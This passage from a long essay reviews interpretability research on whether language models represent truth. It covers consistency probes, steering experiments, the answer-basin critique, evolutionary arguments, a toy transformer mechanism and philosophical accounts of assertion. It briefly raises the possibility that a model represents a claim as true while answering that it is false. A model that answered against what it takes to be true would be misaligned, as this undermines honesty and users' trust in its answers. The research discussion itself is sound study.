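| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two probes give opposite answers about the shape of the earth but have the same loss. The method therefore sorts statements into two groups without identifying which group is true, and researchers have to decide that afterwards. Its accuracy cannot fall below 50 percent because a probe that is usually wrong becomes usually right when they swap the names of the groups.

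Burns and colleagues reported that their probe was more than 80 percent accurate on many sets of statements, slightly better than the models' own answers. If a probe is more accurate than a model's answers, the model might represent a claim as true but answer that it is false. But the probe was only 62.1 percent accurate in GPT-J, the one model in the study that worked like today's conversational models, compared with 84.8 percent in the best model.

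When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the method on LLaMA 30b with simple factual statements, the probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50 to 57 percent of the time. In two of the three layers reported, the probes had mostly learned which statements contained a negation, despite the adjustment meant to hide it. In the last layer, for instance, the probes gave plain statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although about half of each kind were true. In the remaining layer, the probes had found some other pattern that was equally useless for detecting truth.

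### Why coherence cannot single out truth

A better adjustment might have hidden the negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the method would still face a deeper problem. The probabilities of any proposition and its negation add up to 1, whether the proposition is "Canberra is the capital of Australia" or "it is true and commonly believed that Canberra is the capital of Australia".

Suppose the probabilities are as follows:

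| | Commonly believed | Not commonly believed |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Canberra is not the capital | 0.06 | 0.04 |

A probe for truth should give the claim 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90 and its negation 0.10. A probe for "true and commonly believed" should give the claim 0.60 and the opposite, "false or not commonly believed", 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.40. Both pairs add up to 1, and the same would happen with any other property in place of common belief. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 therefore does not distinguish the two probes.

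The argument depends on the second probe testing the negated sentence for "false or not commonly believed". If it tested both sentences for "true and commonly believed", it could give "Canberra is not the capital" at most 0.04, because the negation is true and commonly believed only if the original claim is neither true nor commonly believed. The two numbers would add up to no more than 0.64, and the loss would penalise them.

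This difficulty does not arise for common opinion. If most people believed Sydney was Australia's capital, a probe for common opinion might give that claim a probability of 0.99 and its negation 0.01, while a probe for truth might give them 0.01 and 0.99. Both probes would have a loss of 0.0001.

Testing combinations of claims would help somewhat, because majority opinion can be inconsistent. Suppose one person believes that Canberra is Australia's capital and that Sydney is its largest city, a second believes only the first claim, and a third believes only the second. Two of the three believe each claim, but only one believes both. A probe that tracked majority opinion would therefore classify each claim as true but their combination as false. However, no consistency test could rule out a probe that tracked the beliefs of one consistent person, or what is true in a consistent work of fiction.

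Coherence is still a useful test of a representation found in some other way. Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence in their models. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured coherence in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither, using nonsense such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" as examples of neither. They then probed statements of the form "Given x, P" to estimate how strongly the model would still support P if it assumed x.

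At most 0.21 percent of pairs in any model and subject had exactly coherent probabilities, but most were close. Making them coherent would typically have required adjusting each probability by 1.5 percentage points for claims about cities, 5.2 points for medical claims and 6.2 for word definitions. Some of this near-coherence may come from the probes. Dies and colleagues trained the probe for conditionals on labels that followed the same logic as the coherence test, so it could have learned part of the pattern from those labels.

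They were mainly interested in stability, which they define as the share of other claims, among those the model does not reject, that can be assumed without pushing a belief below its threshold. For example, a model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as possible. Its belief about Oslo would then be less stable than its belief about Paris.

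To test whether this affected behaviour, Dies and colleagues matched pairs of claims to which the probe had assigned similar probabilities, then challenged the model three times on each claim. The model's support for the less stable claim changed more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The effect was clear in only 11 combinations, and the opposite effect was clear in one. This is some evidence that the probe measures something connected, though only loosely, with the model's behaviour.

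### Uniformity

A uniform representation encodes truth in the same way for every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, because it concerns what researchers can do with a representation at least as much as what the model does with it. They allow that a complicated procedure could count as uniform if researchers knew where to look for each kind of claim. For example, researchers might need to look in a later layer for a statement joined by "and" than for a simple one, because the model has to evaluate the parts first.

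The evidence is divided. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took 50 questions at a time and computed the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers. This gave a direction for each of three question sets, which were school science, high-school biology and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with popular misconceptions. In two models with between one and two billion parameters, the three directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities below 0.15 in absolute value (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). In a third small model, Gemma 2 2B, the directions were partly aligned.

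The science direction also raised accuracy on related school subjects by 6 to 20 percentage points over the models' ordinary choices, but it did not help with TruthfulQA. The models may represent correctness differently for different tasks. Or the science direction may pick out the familiar answer, which is usually right in a school test but often wrong in TruthfulQA.

Mendozza and Søgaard, however, found directions that were consistent across subjects when they trained their probes on varied data, and the Qwen3-32B direction in *Social Priors* worked on new statements without adjustment. Probes trained on one narrow subject can detect whatever distinguishes right answers in that subject, so different directions do not prove that a model lacks a shared one. The results also concern different questions, since whether a statement is true is a simpler question than which of several answers best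 fits a test.

### Use

Accurate information inside a model is not a belief if the model does not use it. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. She forecasts the market very well by predicting the opposite of whatever he says. Her forecasts come entirely from what he tells her, but he does not believe them, because he buys shares according to his own predictions.

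Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, provided early evidence that models use the information about truth that probes find in them. They took the difference between a model's average activations for true statements and for false ones as a candidate truth direction. Then, as Herrmann and Levinstein describe, they asked the model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, changed its activations along this direction while it processed the statement, and measured the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False". The changes could make the model treat a true statement as false and a false one as true.

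This experiment goes further than any probe result or the brain scans of people judging sentences, which only recorded activity. But the prompt asked the model to judge truth, so the experiment shows only that the direction affects whether the model answers "True" or "False". A belief should also affect answers that do not mention truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe a possible example of such a test. A model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shifted the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend the newspaper. Even this result would be hard to interpret without knowing the model's goals, since a model whose goal was to get its user wet would give different advice based on the same belief.

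Mendozza and Søgaard report that changing activations along their probes' directions reliably altered behaviour in later processing, with particularly encouraging results for single attention heads. They take this as evidence that models can have beliefs on some functionalist theories, which define a belief by what it does.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that the direction that best detected truthful answers was not the one that most effectively steered the model towards them. This held in all three models they tested, which had between 8 and 12 billion parameters. They compared a range of directions and adjusted how strongly they steered along each one so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions about unrelated text equally.

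This mismatch can arise even if the model uses truth. Suppose a model has two activations. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, plus a number that depends on the sentence's formality. The second is that number alone. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel out formality. But to turn the activations for a false statement into those for an equally formal true one, researchers need to raise the first by 2 and leave the second alone. Steering with the probe's direction would also change the second activation, and therefore formality.

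### Truth, common opinion, plausibility or the next answer

A direction that met all four criteria might still track something other than what the model treats as true. To find out what it tracks, researchers need claims for which the possible interpretations predict different scores. The table shows how high a claim should score under each interpretation.

| Case | What the model takes to be true | Common opinion | Plausibility | The answer it is about to give |
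|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney is the capital of Australia", if most people believed this but the model did not | Low | High | High | Low |
| "An octopus has three hearts", if most people and the model accept this unlikely-sounding fact | High | High | Low | High |
| "Paris is in France", when the model follows an instruction to answer falsely | High | High | High | Low |

No single case is enough, but only a direction that tracks what the model takes to be true should score low in the first case and high in the other two. But researchers must first establish what the model takes to be true. For that, they would have to rely on its behaviour across many other tasks, such as whether it draws the right conclusions from a claim when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie.

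#### Common opinion

Some evidence suggests that models represent truth and common opinion separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used a probe to separate false statements that people believed in an earlier era from statements already regarded as false at the time. This probe was almost at right angles to the probe for truth, so the truth probe probably doesn't measure whether a claim was ever widely believed. It could still measure whether people accept the claim today, because its training labels follow current knowledge. The most useful test cases would be claims that experts accept but most people now reject, though these would not separate truth from expert opinion.

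#### Plausibility

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* also warns that its truth probe may respond to how likely or coherent a statement is. Models do represent something similar. Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026) reports that researchers compared activations for commonplace, improbable and impossible events in models including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. They concluded that such models have at least a basic understanding of the real world.

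An exploratory study in August 2026 suggests that the truth direction in Gemma 3 4B does not measure only plausibility. The study compared truths, ordinary falsehoods and statements that could not possibly be true on 15 topics. The truth probe separated impossible statements from true ones well (AUROC 0.93). A probe that measured only plausibility should also score impossible statements below ordinary falsehoods, but the AUROC for that comparison was 0.20, far below chance, which suggests that the probe usually placed impossible statements closer to the truth. A different direction separated the two kinds of falsehood perfectly on topics left out of training.

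The model's own answers did not reflect this distinction. It labeled 12 of the 15 ordinary falsehoods as contradictions. The result comes from one small model and few topics, so it is only weak evidence against a single scale running from certain to impossible.

#### The answer the model is about to give

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that probes and steering target the probabilities of the model's own answers, not concepts such as correctness. For each question, they group all continuations that lead to the same answer and call their total probability the answer's mass. If a model would answer "Canberra" in 70 percent of its replies, however it phrased them, that answer has a mass of 0.7.

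Yu and colleagues trained two sets of probes on four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models to prefer right answers. They trained the first set on questions where the model itself strongly preferred the right answer, and the second on questions where it strongly preferred the wrong one. They tested both sets on the same new questions about science, social bias and safety. As a baseline, they picked the answer whose words the model gave the highest average probability. In all 12 combinations of model and test, the first set beat the baseline and the second fell below it.

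Yu and colleagues also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labeled only by which one the model assigned a higher probability. On new science questions, these probes identified the right answer 78 percent of the time in Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 50 percent for the baseline. In Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 83 and 65 percent.

This weakens a common argument that models have hidden knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues identified right answers far more often with their directions than with the probabilities of the answers' words. They concluded that models represent more about correctness than their output reveals. But probes that had learned only the model's preferences among wrong answers also beat a similar probability baseline, so the extra accuracy may come from a better measure of which answer the model favours.

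Yu and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against the idea that these probes detect correctness than against the idea that they detect belief. If a model wrongly takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia, a probe for its beliefs should favour Sydney, and so should a probe for the answer it will give. The probes trained on the model's mistakes learned to prefer answers the model disfavoured, and then failed on questions where the model was right.

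The steering results are also ambiguous. In Gemma 3 4B, a direction built to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even when it was wrong. Steering could have this effect by strengthening what the model takes to be true, or simply by making the model more decisive.

Researchers can distinguish a model's belief from its upcoming answer only when the model says something it does not take to be true. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work in which models sometimes encoded the right answer while generating a wrong one, which suggests that a model's belief can differ from its answer. In the paper's conversations with Qwen2.5 7B, however, the reading of a truthfulness probe moved with the answer the model kept.

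#### What the conversation treats as settled

In a conversation, a probe may also be detecting what the text so far has established. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that truth probes' verdicts on a claim depend on the sentences before it. A believer's verdicts should depend on evidence, so this is not a fault in itself. But if a probe's output shifted as much after "Imagine that the cup is blue" as after a reliable report that the cup is blue, the probe would be tracking acceptance rather than belief.

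Models can keep track of whose view a text describes. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) told models that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red. Capable models answered "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup. The researchers traced this to two mechanisms, one that holds the colour and one that selects whether to read Anna's belief or reality.

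When researchers moved the contents of the first mechanism from Anna's belief to reality, or the reverse, the answer shifted 87 to 95 percent of the way to the transferred colour in three models, according to the study's web page. The stored colour therefore seems not to be marked as real or merely believed. The selecting mechanism keeps the two apart, much like the scope operators that Cosmides and Tooby propose for human minds. Probing the stored colour for a truth tag would reveal nothing, although the model correctly answers questions about both Anna's belief and reality.

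## Why a system not built for truth may track it

Some critics think they can rule out truth tags in language models without examining any activations. They argue that because training rewards a model for predicting the next token and never for representing what is true, nothing inside the model can track the truth. Shanahan drew this conclusion about bare models in 2022. Emily Bender and her colleagues had made a similar argument in 2021, in the paper that popularized the term "stochastic parrot" for language models. They described a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without regard to what the forms mean, in a passage quoted by Levinstein and Herrmann.

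The same inference applies to brains. Natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, whether or not the animal's beliefs are true. If a system can track the truth only when the process that shaped it rewarded truth, then people do not track the truth either.

### A goal and the means to it

Levinstein and Herrmann object that this confuses a goal with the means to it. They give the example of an investor who cares only about her returns. She needs beliefs about companies to decide what to buy, so it would be a mistake to conclude from her goal that she has none.

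In decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, an ideal decision maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose a share will gain $50 if a company's new drug works and lose $40 if it doesn't. An investor who thinks the drug has a 60 percent chance of working expects to gain 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 40 = $14, so she buys. If the real chance is only 30 percent, the purchase loses 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 50 = $13 on average. So even if she values only money, she makes more when her probabilities are accurate.

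Truth could be useful to a language model in the same way. A model that represents where Burundi is can continue many texts about Rwanda and its neighbours. But accuracy does not always help with prediction, since "Twinkle, twinkle" continues with "little star" whatever the facts about stars. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that some conditions put little pressure on a system to form accurate beliefs, and that others favour having no beliefs at all. They cite several models of when an animal benefits from learning about its surroundings before acting. If the cues are unreliable, for instance, a fixed response may work better.

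They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Their objection removes an argument against truth-tracking, but it does not show that any particular system tracks the truth. Whether one does depends on how much accuracy contributes to what its training or evolution rewarded.

### Cheap false alarms

Many philosophers think accurate beliefs greatly helped our ancestors survive. W. V. Quine wrote that creatures whose inductions are always wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". Ruth Millikan and David Papineau held that the function of beliefs is to help actions succeed. If a thirsty animal goes to the valley because it believes there is water there, it will get a drink only if the belief is true.

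Others have doubted that evolution favours truth as such. Patricia Churchland argued in 1987 that a nervous system's main job is to move the body in ways that keep the animal alive, and that truth comes last. Stephen Stich argued that evolution can favour overcautious ways of forming beliefs, which produce many false alarms but few fatal mistakes.

Suppose that predators cause 5 in every 100 rustles in the grass. An animal uses 1 unit of energy when it runs away, and loses 200 if it stays when a predator is there. A jumpy animal believes at every rustle that a predator is coming, and runs. A careful animal listens first and runs only if it believes a predator is there. It recognises four predators in five and never mistakes the wind for one.

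| Per 100 rustles | Correct beliefs | Cost of running | Cost of missed predators | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumpy animal | 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Careful animal | 99 | 4 | 200 | 204 |

The jumpy animal is wrong 95 percent of the time, yet it loses less than half as much as the careful one. Its advantage comes from running, not from its false beliefs. Imagine a third animal that listens like the careful one but also tracks how sure it is. When it hears nothing alarming, there is still one chance in 96 that a predator is there. It would lose about 2.1 units on average by staying (200 divided by 96) and 1 by running, so it runs every time. It loses 100 units in total, the same as the jumpy animal, without having to believe that every rustle is a predator. Bratman's planner similarly budgets for the highest costs without believing that they will occur.

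So when false alarms do little harm, selection favours cautious behaviour. It favours false beliefs only if an animal cannot act cautiously without them, or if keeping track of probabilities uses too many resources. In this example, the third animal gains nothing from its accuracy because it has only one decision to make and always makes it the same way.

That changes when the same beliefs guide another decision. Suppose the animal must leave its young at one of two waterholes. Predators cause five in 100 rustles at the first and 25 in 100 at the second. After 100 rustles at each, the jumpy animal remembers 100 predators at each, so it has no basis for choosing. The third animal remembers four at the first and 20 at the second, so it can pick the safer one.

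A perceptual error can help in one task and hurt in another. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) describes Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away and so escapes in time. If the animal underestimated all distances by a third, it would also misjudge its jumps. The commenter adds that Adrienne Prettyman has described real cases in which systematic inaccuracies in human spatial vision make it easier to tell things apart.

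In their 2009 paper on misbelief, Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett looked for false beliefs that evolution favoured. They rejected most candidates and kept mainly "positive illusions", such as people's tendency to think too well of themselves. If they are right, useful false beliefs exist but are uncommon.

### Does fitness beat truth?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue more broadly that evolution does not generally favour accurate perception. Hoffman and Singh (2012) point out that an action's payoff depends on the world, the animal, its current state and what it is doing. A pond that is useful to a thirsty deer is useless to one that has just drunk. According to a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, a strategy that maximises expected payoff consistently does better than one that estimates the true state of the world.

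The theorem does not rule out accurate beliefs, because an animal can maximise its expected payoff by using accurate probabilities, as the third animal did. Hoffman's argument is stronger for animals that can distinguish only a few things. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) give the example of a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. Very fresh and very salty pools are equally bad, so the frog gains nothing by telling them apart. Hoffman would expect it to evolve to perceive pools as "good" or "bad" rather than as more or less salty.

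But suppose the frog also eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. When hungry, it needs to tell the fresh pools from the salty ones, but both look "bad" to it. Hoffman and Singh had considered whether serving several goals would make perception more accurate. They saw no reason in principle why it should, but left the question open until someone modelled it.

Berke and colleagues simulated animals that chose among 11 quantities of a resource but could see only two colours. An animal tuned to a single payoff might see the middle quantities as green and both extremes as red. The researchers counted an animal's perception as accurate if each colour covered one unbroken range, for example red for 1 to 5 and green for 6 to 11. Each generation of 1,000 animals made 100 choices. The more successful animals left more offspring, which inherited their parents' perception with occasional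 random changes. After 1,500 generations, the researchers recorded which kind of perception was most common.

| Number of different tasks | Simulations in which accurate perception won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With one task, accurate perception usually won only when the best quantities happened to lie near one end of the range. The researchers had drawn the tasks at random, so many were alike. When they instead used just two tasks with payoffs as different as possible, accurate perception won every time. It won in 91 percent of simulations when the payoffs overlapped by about half.

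These results depend on the animals' perception staying the same across tasks. If an animal's perception changed with its goals, it could distort the world in a different useful way for each goal. Berke and colleagues think that human perception is largely fixed, since visual illusions persist even when people know about them, but they acknowledge that this view is controversial. Their standard of accuracy was also low, because perception counted as accurate even though it could tell an animal only whether a quantity was above or below a certain level.

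In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva has since proved a general version of Hoffman's result, which covers the special case of a single task. The proof uses the average squared difference in value between any two states of the world, taken across all the tasks an animal faces. Suppose a fresh pool and a salty one are both worth 0 to a frog for laying eggs, but worth 10 and 0 for feeding. If the frog only lays eggs, the average is 0, and it loses nothing by perceiving the two pools as the same. If half of its tasks are feeding, the average is (0 + 100) / 2 = 50, and it loses food by confusing them. With enough capacity, the best fixed perception distinguishes every pair of states whose average is above zero, and can ignore the other differences.

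Evolution may still fail to reach this optimum. Dalla Riva simulated six kinds of environment in which the animals had enough percepts to distinguish every state. Fully accurate perception spread to about 65 percent of the population in the environment where the tasks separated the states most clearly, and to about 15 percent in the environment with the next clearest separation. It remained rare in the other four, because confusing two states with nearly equal values does an animal very little harm.

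Dalla Riva intends the theory to cover any fixed representation that serves several purposes, including those that machine learning produces. A language model must use the same parameters to predict recipes, court reports and arguments about geography, which should favour representations that are useful for all of them. But the comparison is imperfect because a model's activations for a claim depend on the text before it, and to that extent the model is more like an animal whose perception changes with its goals.

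### Truth as a clue to the next word

It is still unclear why representing truth in particular would help a model predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann mention that statisticians often predict what they can observe by estimating something they cannot. Someone predicting a series of coin tosses, for example, may estimate the coin's bias, although she sees only heads and tails. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that estimating how truthful a text is can help a model predict it in the same way.

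Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis holds that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. An author who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the earth is flat. A model that identifies the claim about the moon as false can therefore better predict what comes next.

A toy world illustrates how large the benefit is. Every text in it has the form "France Paris Japan Tokyo". A share ρ of the texts are truthful, meaning both capitals are correct. In the rest, a program picks both capitals at random from a very long list. A model that has memorised the capitals but never checks whether a text is truthful will give the correct second capital a probability of about ρ every time. A model that also checks the first capital can predict better. After "France Paris Japan" it can give "Tokyo" a probability close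 to 1, and after "France Lima Japan" it should spread its probability evenly over the whole list.

Researchers measure prediction errors as a loss, here in bits, which is higher when the word that appears was less probable according to the model. Before it checks, the model is uncertain about whether the text is truthful and, if it is not, about which random capital comes next. Checking removes only the uncertainty about truthfulness. This lowers the average loss by the binary entropy of ρ,

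H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

For ρ = 0.8, that is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits.

| Share of truthful texts (ρ) | Reduction in loss from knowing whether a text is truthful |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 0.8 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

A model benefits most from distinguishing truthful texts from untruthful ones when the two are equally common. If 99 percent of texts are truthful, it loses little by assuming that all of them are.

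Ravfogel and colleagues found that even the small benefit was enough. They trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on texts of this form, 99 percent of them truthful. The model learned nearly all of the 512 facts within the first 1,000 batches of training examples, but a probe could not distinguish true from false texts using the model's activations until about 7,500 batches, when the two separated abruptly. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the correct answer after a false statement. The separation came later when 99.9 percent of the texts were truthful and did not occur when all of them were.

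### How the toy model detects a false statement

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how an even simpler version of the model, with fixed attention, detects a mismatch. When the model reads a country, it recalls the country's capital and subtracts the country itself. When it reads a capital, it recalls the country and subtracts the capital. For a country x followed by a capital y, these contributions add up to

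v = −e(x) + e(country of y) + u(capital of x) − u(y).

Here e and u are vectors of length 1 that stand for countries and capitals, all at right angles to one another. In the trained model, each term has its own positive coefficient. With all four coefficients set to 1, the sums are easy to follow:

| | France | Japan | Paris | Tokyo | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" contributes | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
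| "Paris" contributes | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | |
| "Tokyo" contributes | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | |
| Sum for "France Paris" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum for "France Tokyo" | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Everything cancels when the text agrees with the model's memory. Otherwise, four numbers remain, and the vector's length is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2.

A linear probe cannot yet use this difference. "Japan Paris" gives the vector (1, −1, −1, 1), the opposite of the one for "France Tokyo", and the true statements lie halfway between them, so no linear boundary can separate the true statements from both false ones.

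The model's next step, normalisation, solves this problem by dividing the vector by its length. Suppose the vector also contains a constant component of length 1, at right angles to the rest. After a true statement, the rest is zero, so the whole vector has length 1 and the constant stays at 1. After a false statement, the rest has length 2, so the whole vector has length √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, and the constant shrinks to about 0.45. A probe can identify false statements from this component, whichever country and capital they mention. Attention in the actual model averages the words' contributions, which makes the leftover numbers smaller, but the contributions still cancel when the statement is true.

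Normalisation also shrinks the scores from which the model computes its next prediction. The model therefore becomes less confident after a false statement, as it should if another false statement is likely to follow. This is close to a truth tag, because a signal that does not depend on the particular fact affects what the model does next. The model acquired this signal by learning to predict the next word, without anyone designing it or labelling text as true or false.

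### From the toy model to real text

The hypothesis matters for real models only if truth and falsehood cluster in the text they learn from. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. About 2.1 percent of the labelled mentions were of events that did not happen. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be of such events 0.044 percent of the time. The actual figure was 0.09 percent, about twice that.

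This is weak support for the hypothesis. These labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether the article is correct. A truthful report that two planned meetings did not take place contains two "false" events but no false statements. The clustering was also slight. When one event mention in an article was "false", the chance that another was too rose only from about 2 percent to about 4 percent, whereas in the toy world every false statement came from an untruthful text. Collections of rumours and hoaxes might show stronger clustering, but Ravfogel and colleagues did not examine them.

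Better evidence comes from testing how Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, responds to false statements. Researchers asked it to complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability it gave the correct language was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones. The researchers then shifted the activations in one layer in the direction from their average for false statements to their average for true ones. The probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false sentences.

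This result strengthens the case that large models use the truth directions that probes find. Marks and Tegmark had their model label a statement "True" or "False". Here, the model only had to complete a sentence, and shifting the truth direction still changed its answer. However, the test covered only one kind of fact.

The toy mechanism probably does not explain how large models represent truth. In Pythia 6.9B, a larger model with copies saved throughout training, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the model's recall of facts and the probe's accuracy improved together, without the long delay they had seen in the toy model. They also found no sign that normalisation produced the separation, which emerged gradually over many layers. They present the toy model as showing one way truth directions can arise, and expect large models to use others as well.

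### When "true" means frequent

In the toy model, the "true" capital of a country is the one that appears with it most often. If the researchers had paired Australia with Sydney in 99 percent of the texts, the model would have recalled Sydney, and "Australia Canberra" would have produced the signal for a false statement. The signal therefore shows that a claim conflicts with what the model memorized, so it tracks the facts only as far as the training text does.

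Real text gives a model more information than how often each claim appears. As Ravfogel and colleagues note, real facts constrain one another in ways that the toy world leaves out. Even if most authors wrote that Sydney was Australia's capital, articles about parliament, embassies and official visits would keep mentioning Canberra. Text also describes what happens to people who are wrong. Suppose a story says that a man thinks his train leaves at eleven, but it left at ten and he reaches the platform at half past ten. To predict correctly that he will find no train, a model has to distinguish the facts of the story from what the man believes.

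These constraints should favour true claims over false ones that conflict with each other, but not over false ones that form a consistent system. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with the right solution and once with a wrong one. In some sets the errors were random, and in others they all followed a single false rule.

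Krestnikov measured how a model divided its probability between the right solution and all the wrong ones that the error-generating program could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the right solution 50 percent. Comparing the right solution with only one wrong one would have been misleading. With ten equally likely errors, the same model would give each error only 5 percent, so it would seem to favor the right solution even though it gave right and wrong solutions equal probability overall.

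When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59 percent of the probability to the right solution, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors followed the consistent false rule, the 86-million-parameter model assigned 49 percent to the right solution. Models of up to three billion parameters also did worse when the errors had a learnable pattern, with the right solution's share falling from 5 points above an even split to 7 points below it.

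An exception to the pattern is another set of problems, where a false rule affected only the first multiplication in each solution. The right solution received 56 percent there, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. Krestnikov originally expected models to favor the truth because a consistent rule takes less information to store than a collection of unrelated errors, but two experiments designed to confirm this did not.

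The preference for truth in these experiments was therefore modest, and it mostly disappeared when the errors were systematic. The models also had no other source of information about the problems. A consistent falsehood about Australia would have to fit everything else people write about the country, which is much harder than making a consistent error in a set of sums.

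## Assertion without belief

A system can track the facts accurately and still say something else. Liars do this and still make assertions, so a speaker can assert something without believing it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) lists six views of assertion. One holds that the word "assertion" picks out no single interesting act, and another defines assertion by its use of declarative sentences. The other four explain it by the expression of belief, the common ground of a conversation, commitment, or a rule.

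### What a speaker does in asserting something

On the expression view, a speaker can express a belief she lacks, because expressing it depends on what she intends her hearer to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives a definition of assertion from Paul Grice's 1957 account of meaning. On this definition, a woman asserts that the shop is closed if she intends her words to make a hearer believe it, and intends him to recognise that intention and believe her partly because he recognises it. John Searle objected that speakers need not aim to convince anyone. For example, a minister who repeats a denial that nobody will believe has still asserted it. For Searle, the minister only has to intend his audience to understand that he is vouching for the claim's truth.

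Neither definition requires the speaker to believe the claim, but Grice's requires her to think about other people's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion* points out that some autistic people fail false-belief tests although they plainly make assertions and can tell truth from falsehood. If they do not understand what belief is, they cannot intend to make anyone believe anything.

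Robert Stalnaker's model of assertion concerns the common ground, which is whatever the participants accept for the purposes of the conversation. Suppose two colleagues don't know whether a meeting room is free or whether its projector works, which leaves four possibilities. If one says "The room is free" and the other accepts this, two possibilities remain. Repeating this would rule out nothing more, and saying that the room is taken would contradict what they have accepted. Neither colleague has to believe that the room is free, but both must keep track of what they have accepted. The model does not fully define assertion, because "Suppose the room is free" also rules out two possibilities. Andreas Stokke therefore proposed that suppositions go into a temporary common ground and assertions into an official one.

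Robert Brandom explains assertion by what it commits the speaker to. Someone who asserts a claim takes on a duty to defend it against reasonable challenges and entitles others to repeat it and draw conclusions from it. In John MacFarlane's version, she can also refer the challenger to whoever told her, or withdraw the claim. For C. S. Peirce and William Alston, the speaker agrees to accept blame if the claim turns out to be false. None of these commitments depends on her beliefs. However, a speaker who could never produce a reason or notice a good objection could not carry out Brandom's duty, so his account requires some regulation for truth, at least in what she says afterward.

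Timothy Williamson defines assertion by the rule that you must assert something only if you know it. An utterance that breaks the rule is still an assertion, just as a speeding driver is still subject to the speed limit. Other philosophers have proposed weaker rules. Matthew Weiner requires only that the claim be true, Jennifer Lackey only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe it, and Kent Bach only that the speaker believe it.

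Williamson's rule explains why "How do you know?" is a natural response to an assertion, and why it seems wrong to tell someone "Your ticket did not win" merely because the odds were against it. But suppose a woman says "I have a cat at home", unaware that thieves have just taken the cat. She has broken both Williamson's rule and Weiner's, yet she seems to have said the right thing. Keith DeRose replies that someone can break a rule without deserving blame if she had good reason to think she was following it.

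Experiments on ordinary speakers first seemed to favour rules that require truth. John Turri ran a 2013 study about a collector whose inventory wrongly listed a 1990 Rolex, and most participants said she should not tell a guest she owned one. Later researchers asked whether such a statement was permissible or appropriate, and most participants said it was. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann traced the conflict to the word "should", which can refer to what would achieve the speaker's aims or to what the rules allow. When they made clear they meant the rules, participants' answers favoured a rule like Lackey's.

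### Five speakers who test the accounts

Lackey supports her rule with the case of Stella, a teacher who firmly believes in creationism but knows that the evidence favours evolution. Stella tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion, and most people would say Stella has done her job properly.

Four other speakers differ from her in instructive ways:

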